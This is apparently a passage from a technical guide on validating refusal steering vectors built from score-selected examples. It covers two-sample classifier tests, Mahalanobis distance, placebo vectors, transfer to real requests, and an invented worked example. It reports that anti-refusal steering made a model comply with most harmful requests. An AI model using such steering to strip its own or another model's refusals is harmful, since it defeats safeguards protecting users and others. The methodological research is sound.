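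The test has modest power (chance of detecting a real difference) at this size. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would pass the threshold only 30% of the time, and one with 60% would pass 74% of the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets because some of the data is needed for training. It also notes that they lose power because accuracy can take only a limited number of values.

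The selected and unselected groups can differ in size if the researcher measures the classifier's error rate in each group and averages the two, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) does. A classifier that labelled every input "unselected" would otherwise score 97% accuracy on 128 selected and 4,872 unselected inputs.

Statistical significance means less here than in most uses of the test. Selecting by a score makes the groups different by design, so a good classifier with enough data will usually separate them. The exception is a score unrelated to anything the classifier can learn, such as an arbitrary hash of the text. A classifier that reads activations may also just relearn a score computed from them. Giving it the text, or a list of text features, and checking what it relies on is more informative. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the inputs it classifies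 most confidently and the features with the most weight.

Another check is whether two groups still differ after accounting for a known difference, such as length. The classifier method in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reweights one group so that its known properties have the same distribution as in the other. If nothing else differs, any classifier's weighted accuracy at telling the groups apart is one half. For selected inputs, this works only if the unselected group contains enough texts of similar length to reweight.

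#### When a detectable difference is harmless

A selected set can fail the classifier test and still give the right vector. Suppose the score correlates at −0.7 with request length in both poles. A classifier could then identify the selected requests from length alone with about 80% accuracy. But if length affects the activations equally in both poles, the shifts cancel in the vector.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) makes a similar distinction between harmful and harmless shifts in the input data of deployed models, where shifts are constant and often harmless. It suggests training a classifier to tell new data from the original data, getting correct labels for the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and measuring the deployed model's accuracy on them. For a refusal vector, one could take the inputs that look most typical of the selected set, check whether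 the model actually refuses or answers them, and recompute the vector without them. If the vector hardly changes, those inputs are probably not the problem.

A set can also pass the test and still give the wrong vector. Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent entries with equal variance, and that selection moves the mean by one standard deviation along one axis. A classifier that used only that axis would be 69% accurate. One that used the means of 64 training examples from each group would be only about 52% accurate, because the combined noise in the other 4,095 entries would be much larger than the difference.

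### Why judging one example at a time fails

Many out-of-distribution detectors give each input its own score. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean, relative to how much activations normally vary in that direction. For an activation h, with mean μ and covariance Σ estimated from reference data, its square is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Consider an activation with two uncorrelated entries whose variances are 9 and 1. A point 3 units from the mean has D² = 1 if it lies along the first axis and D² = 9 if it lies along the second, because values that far from the mean are much rarer along the second axis.

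Current detectors of this kind can work very well. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to make its inverse reliable. With activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, the distance detected requests outside an assistant's intended range with an AUC of 0.90 and separated one collection of sentences from others with an AUC of 0.95. A more complex detector based on a diffusion model scored almost the same on both tasks.

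In these tests, the unusual inputs came from a different task or collection, but examples selected from a pool may each look ordinary. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions. D² then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, and selecting the top 1% along one axis raises the average by only about 6. A detector that used D² to tell selected examples from random ones would have an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

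The drift is obvious in the set as a whole, because averaging cancels the variation in individual examples and leaves what they have in common. The mean of 128 such examples lies 2.67 standard deviations from the pool mean along the selected axis. The standard error of a mean of 128 is 0.088 standard deviations, so the shift is 30 standard errors.

We can still detect this shift without knowing its axis by computing the distance for the mean of the set. For 128 random examples, 128 times the D² of their mean would again average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Selection adds 128 × 2.67² ≈ 910, or about ten standard deviations. In practice, Σ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the threshold should come from random subsets rather than this formula.

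Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests for a shift between datasets cannot show whether a particular example is out of distribution. Detectors that check examples one at a time are therefore still useful for finding corrupted text or other foreign inputs in a selected set, but finding none is not evidence that the set is representative.

### The same selection inside one pole

Selecting within a single pole shows what the score contributes when there is no contrast between refusing and answering. The researcher ranks only the answered requests, keeps the usual number from the top, and subtracts the mean of the whole pole. The result is a placebo vector containing the characteristics that the score favours among answered requests, plus sampling noise. Doing the same with the refused requests gives a second placebo vector.

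Steering with the shifts Δ₋ and Δ₊ from the earlier check shows how they affect the model's behaviour. The researcher scales each shift to unit length, steers with it at a range of strengths, and compares the results with those from placebo vectors built from random subsets. If steering with Δ₊ only makes refusals shorter or more apologetic, the drift may be harmless to someone who just wants more refusals.

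If a placebo vector changes how often the model refuses, the score may be ranking clear refusals above hesitant ones, which is useful. Alternatively, the pole may contain mislabelled requests, or the score may favour a topic that the model tends to refuse. Reading the top and bottom of the ranking should help distinguish these explanations.

A sideways drift that has a weak effect on its own may still do harm when combined with a change along the refusal direction, because later layers do not respond to the two changes separately. The selected vector therefore needs testing too.

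For neuron labels, a comparable placebo is to look for patterns in the top texts for a random direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

### Results on unselected inputs

The check that takes the most work is also the closest to what most people want to know. The researcher draws requests at random from usage data and steers the model on them separately with the vector built from the selected examples, the vector built from the whole pool, and vectors built from random subsets. If there are no usage data, the next best choice is a random sample of the pool, held out when building all of these vectors. The labels must also be independent of the score.

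#### Vectors outside the data they came from

A suitable measure is Tan and colleagues' relative steerability. Steerability is how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rises with the dose. Relative steerability is the steerability of a vector built from other data divided by that of a vector built from the target data, with both tested on the target data. If the selected vector scores 1.2 on real requests and a vector built from real requests scores 1.5, the relative steerability is 0.8. The ratio is unreliable when the denominator is small, so Tan and colleagues left out cases where it was below 0.25.

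One study extracted steering vectors from multiple-choice questions with ordinary prompts, then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under the altered ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Qwen model. However, steering was weaker on average under the altered prompts. It also transferred less well when the instructions changed the model's behaviour more, though this relationship was fairly weak.

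Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They also built vectors from multiple-choice questions, but tested them on 540 questions written to resemble real use, covering nine behaviours. Steering Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters had no clear benefit, either on the questions that offered a choice or on the open-ended ones.

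The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues kept the multiple-choice questions and changed only the instructions, while Hao and colleagues changed both the questions and how the model had to answer. Hao and colleagues also multiplied a rating of the behaviour by a rating of coherence, so a gain in one could cancel a loss in the other. Neither experiment selected examples by a score, so even a vector from a representative sample of a pool may fail on a different kind of prompt. The remedy is to collect examples closer to real use instead of ranking the old ones differently.

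A larger sample will not fix that either. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the benefit of adding examples levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples. Adding examples did reduce side effects. On the larger model, steering with a vector from a single pair lowered MMLU scores by 60%, compared with about 8% for a vector from 89 pairs.

Average results can also hide large differences between kinds of input. Tan and colleagues balanced their training examples so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but the vectors still worked better for one letter, and which letter depended on the dataset. Results for refusal should therefore be broken down by the request's source and length, and by whether it is blunt or disguised.

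#### Side effects at equal effect

Comparing vectors' side effects at the same dose can be misleading, because one vector may be stronger than another. In Bodin and colleagues' results for single-dataset vectors on Tülu, 50% of responses were incoherent with the WildJailbreak vector at a dose of 8 against refusals, compared with 3% for the PKU-SafeRLHF vector. But at a dose of 6, the WildJailbreak vector already made the model comply with 75% of harmful requests, with 2% of responses incoherent. The PKU-SafeRLHF vector needed a dose of 8 to reach 72%. The two vectors therefore had about the same side effects when they produced similar compliance rates.

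The fair way to compare steering vectors is to increase the strength of each until the model reaches the same target, such as refusing 80% of a fixed set of requests, and then compare the amount of incoherent text, perplexity and exam scores. If a vector cannot reach the target at any strength, that is an important result. Ideally, different sets of requests are used to choose the strengths and to measure the side effects.

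This check depends on the judge and the sample of requests. If a rare failure doesn't occur in 500 requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A bad result doesn't identify the cause, so the checks that take less effort are still worth doing first.

### The checks applied to one refusal set

Take the invented pool from the threshold sweep, with 5,000 refused and 5,000 answered requests. A researcher ranks each pole by the likelihood of the recorded response, keeps the top 128 in each, and makes a table:

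| Property | Refused, all | Refused, selected | Answered, all | Answered, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From dataset A | 40% | 78% | 40% | 43% |
| Median words in the request | 24 | 9 | 22 | 20 |
| Response opens with a stock phrase | 55% | 97% | 12% | 14% |

The refused pole has changed a lot, while the answered pole has hardly changed. The vector from the selected examples has a cosine of 0.75 with the whole-pool vector. Vectors from 99 random subsets average 0.87, and none falls below 0.82, so sampling noise does not explain the lower value.

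The bottom 128 also give a cosine of 0.75. Averaging the top and bottom vectors raises it to 0.93, about what a random subset of 256 would give. The two sets have therefore drifted in opposite directions, as they would if drift were proportional to the score.

The refused mean appears to have moved 8 units sideways. About 4 units of noise are expected, and since squared lengths add, the true shift is about √(64 − 16) ≈ 7 units. The answered mean has moved no more than noise would explain. In the threshold sweep, the drift grows steadily from the top half to the top 1%, with no sudden change that would point to a few corrupted inputs.

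The researcher regresses the score on source, length and stock openings within each pole, then selects examples again by the residual. The cosine rises to 0.85, within the range of the random subsets, so these three properties account for most of the change in direction.

A classifier can still identify the newly selected inputs with 65% accuracy in both poles, above the 57% threshold. It relies mostly on question marks, which are more common in the selected requests. But both poles' means have moved by similar amounts in the same direction, so the researcher does not correct for this difference.

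Steering with the placebo vector from the original refused selection makes refusals shorter and more apologetic, but the model refuses no more often than with random placebo vectors. The sideways part of the original vector therefore seems to represent refusal style. The placebo vector from the new selection has no clear effect.

Finally, the researcher tests all four vectors on 500 randomly chosen user requests that the model normally answers, raising each dose until the model refuses 80% of them:

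| Vector | Dose needed | Incoherent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 6.0 | 2% |
| Random 128 per pole | 6.9 | 3% |
| Top 128 by residual | 7.1 | 3% |
| Top 128 by original score | 8.1 | 9% |

Selecting by the residual has repaired most of the damage but is no better than choosing at random. The researcher uses the whole-pool vector, which needs the smallest dose and requires no extra work after the ranking.
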